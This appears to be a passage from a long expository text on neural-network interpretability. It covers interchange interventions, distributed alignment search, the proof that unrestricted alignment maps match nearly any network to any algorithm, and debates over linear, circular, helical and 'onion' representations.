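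$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\mathcal{N}(b_j \leftarrow s_j) = \mathcal{A}(b_j \leftarrow s_j)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{N}(b \leftarrow s)$ is the network's answer on $b$ after the chosen part of its state has come from $s$, and $\mathcal{A}(b \leftarrow s)$ is the algorithm's answer after the matching replacement. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is just ordinary accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* points out.

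If a researcher had assigned $h_2$ alone to $E_1$, the intervention in the table would still succeed, because $h_2$ is the unit that changed. But if the source's first pair were (1, 0), $h_2$ would be 0 in both source and base, so the network would keep answering "no" when the algorithm switched to "yes". Across all 256 pairings of the 16 possible inputs as base and source, the network and algorithm agree in 176, an IIA of 69%. Assigning both units gives 100%. A unit with no influence, such as C, would score 50%, because half the sources have the same value of $E_1$ as the base.

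Some of these replacements also put the network in a state that no input can produce. When the base's first pair is (1, 0) and the source's is (0, 1), replacing only $h_2$ leaves both $h_1$ and $h_2$ at 1. Each value in an interchange intervention comes from a real input, but there may be no input that produces all the values together.

### Why trained networks need a new description first

In the hand-built network, each variable of the algorithm has its own units. Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" from two hidden units:

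$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The candidate algorithm stores the first input, stores the second and then combines them.

On the base (0, 1), the hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is "false". On the source (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is "true". If we replace the algorithm's stored first input with its source value, the algorithm has two 1s and outputs "true". But if we replace $h_1$ with its source value, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs "false". The intervention fails because each hidden unit mixes the two inputs.

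Rotating the activations by −20° recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ as separate coordinates. If we then replace the first coordinate and rotate back, we get (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true". The network matched the algorithm all along, but we couldn't see this by looking at one unit at a time.

The rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function $\varphi$ that re-describes a layer's activations. Write the re-described base activation as $\varphi(a_b) = (u_b, v_b)$ and the source activation as $\varphi(a_s) = (u_s, v_s)$, where $u$ is the part assigned to the variable under test. The edited activation is

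$$a' = \varphi^{-1}(u_s, v_b)$$

Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some such re-description. Whether a network meets this definition depends on which maps are permitted in the re-description. If the only permitted map is the one that leaves everything unchanged, each variable must have its own separate units. Sutter and colleagues prove that nearly any network implements any algorithm if every invertible map is permitted.

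### Distributed alignment search

Nobody can guess the right rotation for a trained network, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns one:

1. Train a network on the task, then freeze its weights. For hierarchical equality, they trained a small network with three hidden layers of 16 or 32 units and used random vectors as objects. It answered every test question correctly, including those about objects it had not met in training.
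2. Write down an algorithm, which also stays fixed. Choose a layer to examine and the number of dimensions to set aside for each variable.
3. Generate examples, each made up of a base, one or more sources, the variables to replace, and the answer that the algorithm gives after the replacement. The hierarchical equality experiments used 640,000 of these.
4. Start with an arbitrary rotation $R$. For each example, rotate the base and source activations, replace the chosen dimensions, rotate back and run the network's remaining layers.
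5. Measure how far the network's answers are from the algorithm's, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to bring them closer.

The measure in the last step is the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{j}\log p_{\mathcal{N}}(y_j \mid b_j, s_j, R)$$

where $y_j$ is the algorithm's answer and $p_{\mathcal{N}}$ is the probability that the network gives to that answer after the intervention. The rotation is the only thing that changes during the search. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

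Researchers train DAS, like a probe, to find a particular variable. A probe's output goes to the researcher, but DAS puts an edited activation back into the network, and it succeeds only if the network's later layers then produce the right answer. DAS could therefore never succeed with unit C.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues compared three algorithms for the task. One computes both equalities, another computes only the first and leaves the rest to the final step, and the last just stores the first object. For layers of 16 units, with eight dimensions per variable, they report these IIAs:

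| Algorithm and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First equality only, DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object, DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both equalities, best groups of units in a brute-force search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Both equalities, unit-by-unit match closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

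In the first layer, the network behaves exactly as if it had computed the two equalities separately, but only under a rotation. The scores are the best of three runs and come from the data used to fit the rotation. Memorisation is unlikely to explain them, because a rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable numbers and was fitted to 640,000 examples. Sutter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with fresh test data and found a similar pattern for linear maps, including the sharp drop by the third layer.

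A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. A rotation that works for both equalities should also work for the first alone, since a researcher can ignore the second variable. The 0.90 in the second row is therefore probably due to an imperfect search.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which perform at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random network has more accidental structure to search through. The researchers take the experiment as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The check is reassuring for a layer of 16 units, but less so for layers far wider than the input.

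### The relation or the things related

Even a perfect IIA may not establish what a state represents. A layer might merely copy the four objects, leaving later layers to do all the comparing. If we replace both objects in the first pair with those from a source input, we also replace the relation between them. The network's answer then changes exactly as the algorithm requires, even though that layer has not computed whether the objects match.

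Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a real case of this in BERT. They used a version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, as "in a car" follows from "in a taxi". With DAS, they found 256 dimensions in the ninth layer that seemed to represent whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 1.00. They then searched within those dimensions for a representation of a single word's identity and found one with an IIA of 0.98. They concluded that the supposed representation of entailment was really a "data structure" holding the two words.

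The same search within the representation of the first equality reached only 0.51, about chance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues inferred that the equality network had abstracted the relation entirely from the objects. But further experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden layers still encode the first object's identity. The safer conclusion is that no rotation of the kind tested isolates that identity in a form the network uses.

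### When the vehicle is an operation

In the hand-built network, the vehicle for "the first pair matches" is easy to point to. It is the set of activations in which $h_1$ equals $h_2$. After a rotation, the vehicle may no longer correspond to particular units, but it is still a region of activation space. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit in which even this breaks down. It solves the same task with two different intermediate variables:

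$$D_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad D_2 = \big[[x_1 = x_2] = [x_3 = x_4]\big]$$

The output simply copies $D_2$, which is already the answer. $D_1$ carries information about the first pair but affects nothing, just like unit C.

However, an invertible map turns these variables into those of the original algorithm, with $E_1 = D_1$ and $E_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), for example, $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 0, so $E_1$ is 1 and $E_2$ is 0, the same values as in the original algorithm. To set $E_1$ to 0 without changing $E_2$, we have to change $D_1$ to 0 and $D_2$ to 1. The output becomes 1, as the algorithm requires. For any input, the intervention fixes $D_1$ at 0 and gives $D_2$ a new mechanism, $[x_3 \neq x_4]$. The second circuit therefore implements the original algorithm if every invertible map is allowed.

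Changing $D_1$ alone does not affect this circuit's output. In terms of the algorithm, the change alters both $E_1$ and $E_2$, and the two effects cancel out. This is a problem for the obvious view that the set of states in which $D_1$ is 1 represents the first pair as matching. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore argue that the vehicle of the representation cannot simply be a set of points in the space of states. They propose treating it as an operation on the circuit, the intervention that sets $E_1$. In this sense, the circuit represents the first pair as matching when setting $E_1$ to 1 would make no difference to what it does.

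A rotation does not cause this difficulty. In the "and" network, changing the first input from 0 to 1 adds 0.94 to $h_1$ and 0.34 to $h_2$, whatever the second input is. That fixed pattern is a direction in activation space, and we can call it the vehicle. In the second circuit, no single pattern of activity goes with changing $E_1$ from 0 to 1. The change always adds 1 to $D_1$, but it adds 1 to $D_2$ if the second pair matches and subtracts 1 if it does not.

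This strains the ordinary idea of a vehicle. The lines on a road map are there whether or not anyone redraws them, and they help explain how a traveller finds the way. An operation is something a researcher could do to the circuit, but nobody does it while the circuit is running normally. The circuit also shows how much the demand for causal use depends on the choice of map. The demand was meant to exclude idle states such as $D_1$, but the map combines $D_1$ with the active variable $D_2$, and every effect credited to $E_1$ passes through $D_2$.

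Geiger, Harding and Icard still accept that the second circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. With the map, a researcher can control the circuit perfectly and change one of the algorithm's variables while leaving the other alone. They acknowledge that many people will not want to explain the circuit's success by saying that it represents whether a pair matches, and they attribute this reluctance to what we expect of a good explanation. Someone who wants to deny that the circuit implements the algorithm at all has to restrict the permitted maps. Allowing only linear maps would be enough here, since $[D_1 = D_2]$ is exclusive-or with its outputs reversed, and no linear function of $D_1$ and $D_2$ can compute it.

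## The proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm

The second circuit implements the equality algorithm only because an invertible map combines an idle variable with an active one. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists for nearly any network and any algorithm that gives the same answers. So if we allow every invertible map, requiring causal use excludes almost nothing.

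### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns interchange interventions, in which each replacement value comes from a real input. A researcher may re-describe each hidden layer with any invertible function, but must leave the input and the output as they are. Given five assumptions, Sutter and colleagues show that some choice of these functions makes

$$\mathcal{N}(b \leftarrow s) = \mathcal{A}(b \leftarrow s)$$

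for every base $b$ and every source $s$. The result also covers interventions that change several variables at once, each with its own source. The IIA is therefore exactly 100%, over all possible inputs and not just a sample. The assumptions are:

1. We can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of text, because each string contains finitely many tokens from a finite vocabulary, and of digital images. It is not true of arbitrary real numbers, such as the random vectors in the hierarchical equality task, although a computer can store only finitely many of those.
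2. Every layer is injective, so no two inputs share an activation. We have already seen the evidence for transformers. Simpler networks can break this rule, because many of them turn all negative values into 0. Sutter and colleagues looked for collisions in their equality network by running 1.28 million random inputs, repeated the test with ten random seeds, and found none.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some activation must make the rest of the network prefer that answer to all others, but no input has to produce that activation. Language models can fail this condition, because their vocabularies are much larger than their layers are wide, and some tokens may then never come out on top. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.
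4. The algorithm fits inside the network. Each variable needs a unit of its own, in an order that respects the algorithm's steps, and each layer needs at least one spare unit. A large network has room for most algorithms that a researcher would propose.
5. The network solves the task, which means that it agrees with the algorithm on every input. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable because researchers seldom analyse a network that fails at its task. Taken literally, it is false of most language models, which make mistakes. However, we can always redefine the task as whatever the network actually does, and the theorem then covers every algorithm that reproduces the network's answers, including the wrong ones.

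"Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm of manageable size that produces the same outputs as the network. Two such algorithms can still differ completely in their intermediate steps.

### Building the map by hand

A network with four possible inputs is enough to show how the proof works. It takes two bits, $P$ and $Q$, and outputs $P$. The hidden layer copies both bits, so $(h_1, h_2) = (P, Q)$, and the network outputs 1 if $h_1$ is greater than one half. $h_2$ never affects the output.

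The algorithm we want to match takes a pointless detour. It works out whether the bits differ, then uses $Q$ to recover $P$:

$$Z = [P \neq Q], \qquad \text{answer} = [Z \neq Q]$$

Nothing in the network compares the two bits, and no linear map can match the network to this algorithm. With a linear map, the edited value of $h_1$ is the sum of one number that depends on the source and another that depends on the base. To match the algorithm, this sum would have to exceed one half exactly when the source's $Z$ differs from the base's $Q$. No such sum can represent this exclusive-or, for the same reason that no linear probe can detect disagreement between subject and verb.

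An arbitrary invertible map $\varphi$ can do it as follows:

1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and let $\varphi$ send the activation of input $k$ to the point $(k, k)$. Each coordinate now identifies the input by itself. Assign the first coordinate to $Z$ and keep the second as a spare.
2. An interchange intervention takes the first coordinate from source $s$ and the second from base $b$, which gives the point $(s, b)$. If $s$ and $b$ are different, no input produces this point.
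3. For each of these new points, run the algorithm with $Z$ from the source and $Q$ from the base, and write down its answer.
4. Choose an unused activation for which the network already gives that answer, and let $\varphi^{-1}$ send the new point there. The activations (1, 2), (1, 3) and so on all lead to the answer 1, while (0, 2), (0, 3) and so on lead to 0.
5. Pair off the remaining points of the plane in any way that keeps $\varphi$ invertible.

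These are the answers that the algorithm requires:

| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, when the base is (0, 0) and the source is (0, 1), the source's $Z$ is 1 and the base's $Q$ is 0, so the algorithm outputs 1. The intervention produces the point (2, 1), which $\varphi^{-1}$ maps to the activation (1, 2), and the network also outputs 1. The IIA is 100% across all 16 combinations of base and source.

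The network determines only the four answers on the diagonal, where the source and base are the same and the intervention changes nothing. This is why the proof needs a network that solves the task. The other twelve come from the algorithm, because we consulted it when we built the map. If we had started with the more natural algorithm that stores $P$ and then reports it, some of the twelve answers would be different, but the same five steps would match it perfectly to the same network.

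The full proof must cover infinitely many inputs and several layers. A countable set of inputs produces only countably many activations, even if we include every intervention. But uncountably many activations lead to any given answer, because a small enough change to an activation doesn't change the answer. The fourth step therefore never runs out of unused activations. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer, and at each layer the spare coordinate stores the algorithm's earlier variables, including any that an intervention has changed.

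The paper describes the result as an extreme form of overfitting. The map in the proof is a look-up table, and building it requires complete knowledge of the network and its inputs. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

### Learning the maps from data

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn maps with distributed alignment search (DAS), using three kinds of map. The simplest, the identity, leaves the activations unchanged and searches for the best group of units for each variable. An orthogonal map rotates or reflects the activations, as in the original DAS experiments. The most flexible is a reversible network, which splits an activation into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

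$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1)$$

We can use complicated neural networks for $F$ and $G$, because we can always recover $x_2$ and then $x_1$ by subtraction. Stacking more of these layers, or making $F$ and $G$ wider, makes the map more complex.

The team repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, fitting each map to 1.28 million interventions and testing it on 10,000 new ones. Orthogonal maps reproduced the original drop in IIA by the third layer for the two algorithms that compute equalities. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, IIA was close to 100% in every layer. This more flexible map removed the pattern that had seemed to show where the network keeps the two equalities separate.

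They also tried the maps on the first layer of the untrained equality network. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. During training, simpler maps gradually reached similar accuracy.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose which algorithm each network would use. The input was three pairs of objects, and the correct answer was "true" if the second pair matched and at least one of the others did too. One algorithm checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, then combines the results with "or". The other checks whether the second pair matches and whether either of the other pairs does, then combines the results with "and". The researchers trained one set of networks to store the first algorithm's variables in particular units of the second layer, and another set to store the second algorithm's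 variables there.

In that layer, the right algorithm scored 100% under the identity and orthogonal maps, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first set of networks and 65% in the second. With reversible networks as the maps, the difference almost vanished in the first set, and both algorithms scored 100% in the second. This failure to tell the algorithms apart is stronger evidence than the results on ordinary trained networks, because here the researchers knew which algorithm was right, which nobody knows for certain about ordinary trained networks.

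### Language models that have learned nothing

The same problem arises in language models. In the indirect object identification task, a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. It answers with the second name if the order is ABAB and the first if it is ABBA. In the example, the names so far are Juana, Kristi, Kristi, so the order is ABBA and the answer is Juana.

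Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, all small by current standards. They intervened on half the dimensions of a middle layer and fitted each map with two passes through a million interventions. They counted only the two names as possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%.

Reversible networks achieved near-perfect IIA on models with random weights at all four sizes. They also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task, though less accurately than with their random versions. The researchers suggest that these small models deteriorate late in training, when their activations bunch together in a few directions and become harder for a map to use. Whatever the cause, a measure of how well a network implements an algorithm should not be higher before training than after it.

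The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer reversible network scored nearly 100% at every stage of the model's training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and orthogonal maps came close to one only in the fully trained model. Their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The researchers say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis in this case, but they cannot justify that formally. They also note that orthogonal maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

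The complexity of the map needed to match a network to an algorithm therefore seems informative, even when the best achievable score is not. But this brings back the question of how much complexity to allow, which the debate over probes left open.

The theorem does not cover random models, because they do not solve the task. They can still score 100% because every scored run includes an intervention. The source sentence is almost always different from the base, so the map can write in an activation that leads to the right name, whatever the model would have answered without the intervention. Including runs without interventions in the score would show that these models do not solve the task.

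The learned maps worked on sentences that were not in the training data, so they are not simply look-up tables like the one in the proof. However, the map for a random model failed when the names were new as well. The maps were also difficult to train. Scores often stayed low for a long time before jumping, and the researchers found no good alignment in one of five further versions of the largest model, trained from different random seeds. They suspect this was because they had not tuned the training procedure extensively.

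### An algorithm that the maps failed to match

One result seems to contradict the theorem. The third algorithm for the hierarchical equality task stores the first object and makes all the comparisons in the final step. If the trained network meets the theorem's assumptions, some map must match it to this algorithm perfectly. But the reversible networks scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

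Sutter and colleagues first ruled out poor generalisation by the maps, since the IIA was no higher than 55% even on the 1.28 million interventions used for training. When they used only 1,000 training interventions, the map scored over 99% on them. It could memorise this smaller set but not the full one, which suggests that it was too small to express the map in the proof.

They then measured how far apart the network's activations were. Two inputs agree on both equalities if the first pair matches in both inputs or in neither, and the same is true of the second pair. In the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both equalities had activations about 0.0003 apart. The closest inputs that disagreed on at least one were about 0.015 apart, or 45 times as far. In the raw inputs, the second distance was only about twice the first. The network had therefore moved inputs with the same equalities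 very close together without quite merging them. The tiny differences that remain still identify the first object, but the map would have to magnify them.

This explanation also fits the finding that some alignment with the third algorithm was possible early in training and then faded. A larger map that succeeded on the full data would confirm it, but Sutter and colleagues do not report one.

Geiger, Harding and Icard instead see the failure as a sign of how contrived the theorem's maps are, since even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. This is fair for the third algorithm, but reversible networks did learn near-perfect maps for both equality algorithms, and for the indirect object algorithm in random language models. So we can't rely on the difficulty of learning a map to exclude the cases that look trivial. The failure does show that a map of limited size can distinguish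 between algorithms if there is enough data, but the size of the map then helps determine which algorithms count as implemented.

### Several matches or all of them

A network can match more than one algorithm even without exotic maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the criteria that interpretability researchers use guarantee a unique explanation. They trained small networks on Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, several algorithms could be causally aligned with one network, and one algorithm could be aligned with different subspaces of the same network.

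In the small network with units A and B, for example, a researcher can delete either unit and still get the right verb every time. A alone and B alone are therefore two different circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour, and nothing about that behaviour favours one over the other.

Méloux and colleagues show that a criterion can admit several explanations, whereas Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that an unrestricted criterion admits all of them. Having several matches can be harmless. If A and B both carry the same content, the network has two vehicles for it. Two algorithms may also describe the same process in different amounts of detail, like the equality algorithms with one and two intermediate variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as normal that more than one alignment map can connect a network to an algorithm.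 Several matches become a problem when the algorithms give conflicting accounts of the network's intermediate computations.

Restricting the maps would block the construction in the proof, but it would not make every explanation unique or correct. *Parasite Features* (2026) argues that even rotations can fit spurious features, and gives the example of a map that mixes an inert neuron with a direction that controls grammatical number. We can see the effect with some invented values. Suppose that a value $n$ determines the verb, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and that an inert neuron $g$ records the subject's gender, with −2 for masculine and 2 for feminine. A rotation by 45° gives the coordinates

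$$u = \frac{n+g}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{g-n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If we take $u$ from the source and $v$ from the base and then rotate back, the new value of $n$ is

$$n' = \frac{n_s + g_s + n_b - g_b}{2}$$

If the base is a singular masculine subject and the source is a singular feminine one, then $n'$ is (−1 + 2 − 1 + 2)/2 = 1, and the verb becomes plural although both subjects are singular. The subject's gender seems to affect the verb, but the inert neuron had no effect on the verb until the map mixed the two values.

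### Whether control is enough

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and regard it as a stronger version of the triviality arguments that Hilary Putnam and John Searle made about computation. But they do not conclude that the causal definition of implementation is wrong. They adopt an "interventionist" view, on which explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it. An explanation should let us work out what would happen if things were different and, at least in principle, control the outcome. The kind of map used in the proof meets these demands, as the map for the second circuit did, because it lets a researcher control the algorithm's variables one at a time.

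Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem with results, often welcomed, showing that any agent that behaves in a certain way must contain a corresponding internal structure. They suggest that we could welcome the proof too, as a recipe for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm. They therefore apply the same minimal notion of implementation to all these algorithms as they did to the second circuit, while accepting that an implementation need not explain much.

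We can test this reply on the two-bit network. The map does give us control, since we can choose any source and base and the network will give the detour algorithm's answer. But we had to work out all twelve off-diagonal answers before we could build the map, so the network's responses cannot surprise us. A similar table for 1,000 inputs would have 999,000 such entries. By contrast, the rotation that DAS found in the original equality experiment had far too few adjustable numbers to memorise the interventions it fitted. It could easily have failed, so its success is evidence about the network.

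The minimal notion also adds nothing to a description of behaviour. It requires the network and the algorithm to agree on every input, and if the theorem's other assumptions hold, this agreement is sufficient. A random language model does not implement the indirect object algorithm even in this sense, because it gives wrong answers, but we could discover that without looking inside it. In the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use one of two algorithms, both algorithms count as implemented under the minimal notion.

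Geiger, Harding and Icard never claimed that minimal implementation explains much, so a defender could accept all this. But they also suggest that a network's internal states inherit their contents from the algorithm's variables, which makes the consequences worse for representation. The two-bit network would then represent whether $P$ and $Q$ differ, although $Q$ makes no difference to its answers.

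The network would also represent every other property of its input. Let $f(P, Q)$ be any property of the two bits, and consider an algorithm that stores $Z = f(P, Q)$, then answers $P$ if $Z$ has the correct value and the opposite of $P$ otherwise. In normal operation $Z$ is always correct, so the algorithm solves the task and the theorem applies. $Z$ carries information about the property, the algorithm uses it, and setting it to a wrong value produces a wrong answer. $Z$ therefore seems to meet all three conditions for representation. The same construction works for any property of the input and any network that meets the assumptions, provided that the algorithm fits. With unrestricted maps, requiring causal use therefore allows the same contents as the information definition did.

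Geiger, Harding and Icard anticipate this danger. They warn that lax rules for mapping may admit too many claims about representation, and they conclude that causal role alone is not enough to explain behaviour we have not yet observed. They consider restricting the maps to "natural" ones, or adopting an account of content that does not depend on causal role alone. But they point out that any such restriction needs a justification other than control, because every invertible map gives us control.

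## Restricting representations to linear directions

The most common restriction on alignment maps is linearity. Geiger and colleagues ask for a justification that goes beyond control, and linearity has one because a network's own layers can read a linear code directly, while other codes take extra computation to read.

### The hypothesis and the argument for it

The linear representation hypothesis claims that a network encodes a concept as a direction $\phi$. If it does, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the projection $\phi^\top h(x)$, a weighted sum of the entries of the activation $h(x)$ for input $x$, should approximately measure how strongly the concept is present. Adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activation should also change the network's behaviour accordingly. We can call the first operation reading the concept and the second writing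 it.

The weak version of the hypothesis is that networks encode some concepts in this way. The strong version covers all concepts, so an activation is approximately a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Barez and colleagues count the success of linear probes and experiments in which researchers steered a model's behaviour by adding a single direction as support for the weak version. These results provide little evidence about the strong version, because a method that searches only for directions cannot find representations that take another form.

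The argument for linearity is that each unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the current activation, so it can read a linearly encoded property in one step. If the property is the exclusive-or of two stored bits $P$ and $Q$, the next layer has to compute something like "$P$ and $Q$" first, and only the layer after that can read the exclusive-or. So we would expect training to favour linear codes for properties that many later units need.

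But this only shows that linear codes are convenient. If one later component uses a property, the network can encode that property in any way the component can decode. A network with few units may save space by using a code that takes several steps to decode.

Defining "represents" as "encodes linearly" also makes the strong version of the hypothesis true by definition, so no experiment could count against it. To test the hypothesis, we need some other way to recognise a representation, such as what information a state carries and how the network uses it. We can then ask whether linearity excludes states that pass those tests, and whether it admits states that should fail them.

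### Circles and helices

Some apparent counterexamples are still linear in a broader sense. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. In an idealised version, day $k$ has the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

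with Monday as day 0. The first coordinate does not identify the day by itself, since Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine. The two coordinates also depend on each other, because their squares always add up to 1. It would therefore be misleading to treat them as two separate one-dimensional features.

However, each coordinate of a point on the circle is a projection onto a fixed direction, so a linear map can read both coordinates. A researcher can also replace one day with another by swapping the activation's component in a two-dimensional subspace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) separate the claim that features are linear from the claim that each feature is one-dimensional. The circle contradicts only the second claim, and a definition that allows subspaces as well as single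 directions would include it.

The same is true of numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models represent a number as a helix. One coordinate grows with the number, and the others are pairs of sines and cosines that repeat at fixed intervals. A pair that repeats every ten numbers, for example, depends only on the last digit. When a model adds $a$ and $b$, later layers combine the two helices into a helix for $a + b$, which further layers convert into an answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum fitted the activations better than a general-purpose linear summary with 27 dimensions.

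Researchers sometimes cite helices as evidence of non-linear encoding, as *Parasite Features* does. What is certainly non-linear is the computation. Adding two angles requires a formula such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$$

which multiplies coordinates together. But the angles going in and the angle coming out can all lie in linear subspaces, so the format of a representation is a separate matter from the operations that the network performs on it.

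If we count subspaces as representations, we also have to decide what the shape inside a subspace represents. Engels and colleagues concluded that the weekday circle reflects a continuous notion of time, because a time of day in the prompt moved the activation slightly towards a neighbouring day. On this view, a point between Monday and Tuesday might mean late on Monday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day over many prompts and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. Then they moved an early layer's activation along the curve in equal steps. Each step changed later layers and the output only slightly near a day but much more between days, as we would expect if the days were seven separate states.

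Their other experiments also count against a continuous code:

- Naming a clock time in the prompt moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are between 44° and 60° apart. The phrase "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size.
- Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for an event. Moving it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.
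- In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the activations formed seven clusters and did not fill the spaces between them.

Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) had earlier reported that behaviour changed smoothly when they moved activations along a similar curve in a late layer. Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes in late layers. They expect those layers to represent the model's next word, and a gradual shift from one predicted word to another does not require a gradual representation of time.

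A model may not use a circle in its computation. Gupta and colleagues cite Karkada and colleagues (2026), who showed that similar shapes can arise from statistical regularities in the data, and Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to compute. This complicates the claim by Engels and colleagues that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to do arithmetic on days and months. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) measured how regularly activations in image models change as an object's hue goes round the colour wheel. An untrained network scored 0.976 and a trained one 0.868. Sun concludes that much of this structure comes from the input and the architecture.

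### A code that no subspace can separate

Csordás and colleagues found a clearer counterexample in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single state after each item. They trained networks to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. When a network finishes reading, its state is its only record of the sequence. The state therefore carries information about each symbol, and the network uses that information to produce its answer.

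The researchers first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position. They used a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS) that also learns which dimensions belong to which position. If position 2 has its own subspace, swapping the activations in that subspace between two sequences should change only the second symbol in the output. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols.

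The larger networks passed these tests, and the smallest ones failed almost completely. In the smallest networks, Csordás and colleagues noticed that the gates controlling how much each new symbol changes the state closed gradually and together as the sequence went on. This suggested that the network stores every symbol in the same dimensions and marks its position by scale. They call this an onion representation, because a symbol can be identified only after peeling away the larger contributions of others.

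Decimal numbers work in a similar way. The number 0.352 stores the digits 3, 5 and 2 as a single point on a line. We can find the second digit by removing the first, multiplying by 100 and dropping the fraction, but no weighted sum can recover it, because the line has only one direction and all three digits affect the point's position along it.

To test the idea, the researchers learned a vector for each symbol and a scaling factor $s_j$ for each position $j$. To replace symbol $A$ with symbol $B$ at position $j$, they changed the state $h$ to

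$$h' = h + s_j\,(e_B - e_A)$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the learned vectors. The position affects the edit only through its scaling factor. The table gives the share of edits that produced exactly the right sequence, averaged over five networks of each size:

| Units in the state | Repeats sequences correctly, unedited | Subspace for each symbol | Subspace for each pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
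| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

DAS found the right subspaces in small control networks that solved the task without receiving their own previous outputs as input, which suggests that the linear edits didn't fail because of a poor search. The onion edit applies the same symbol vectors at every position, so it is much more constrained than the reversible networks that matched almost anything in Sutter and colleagues' experiments.

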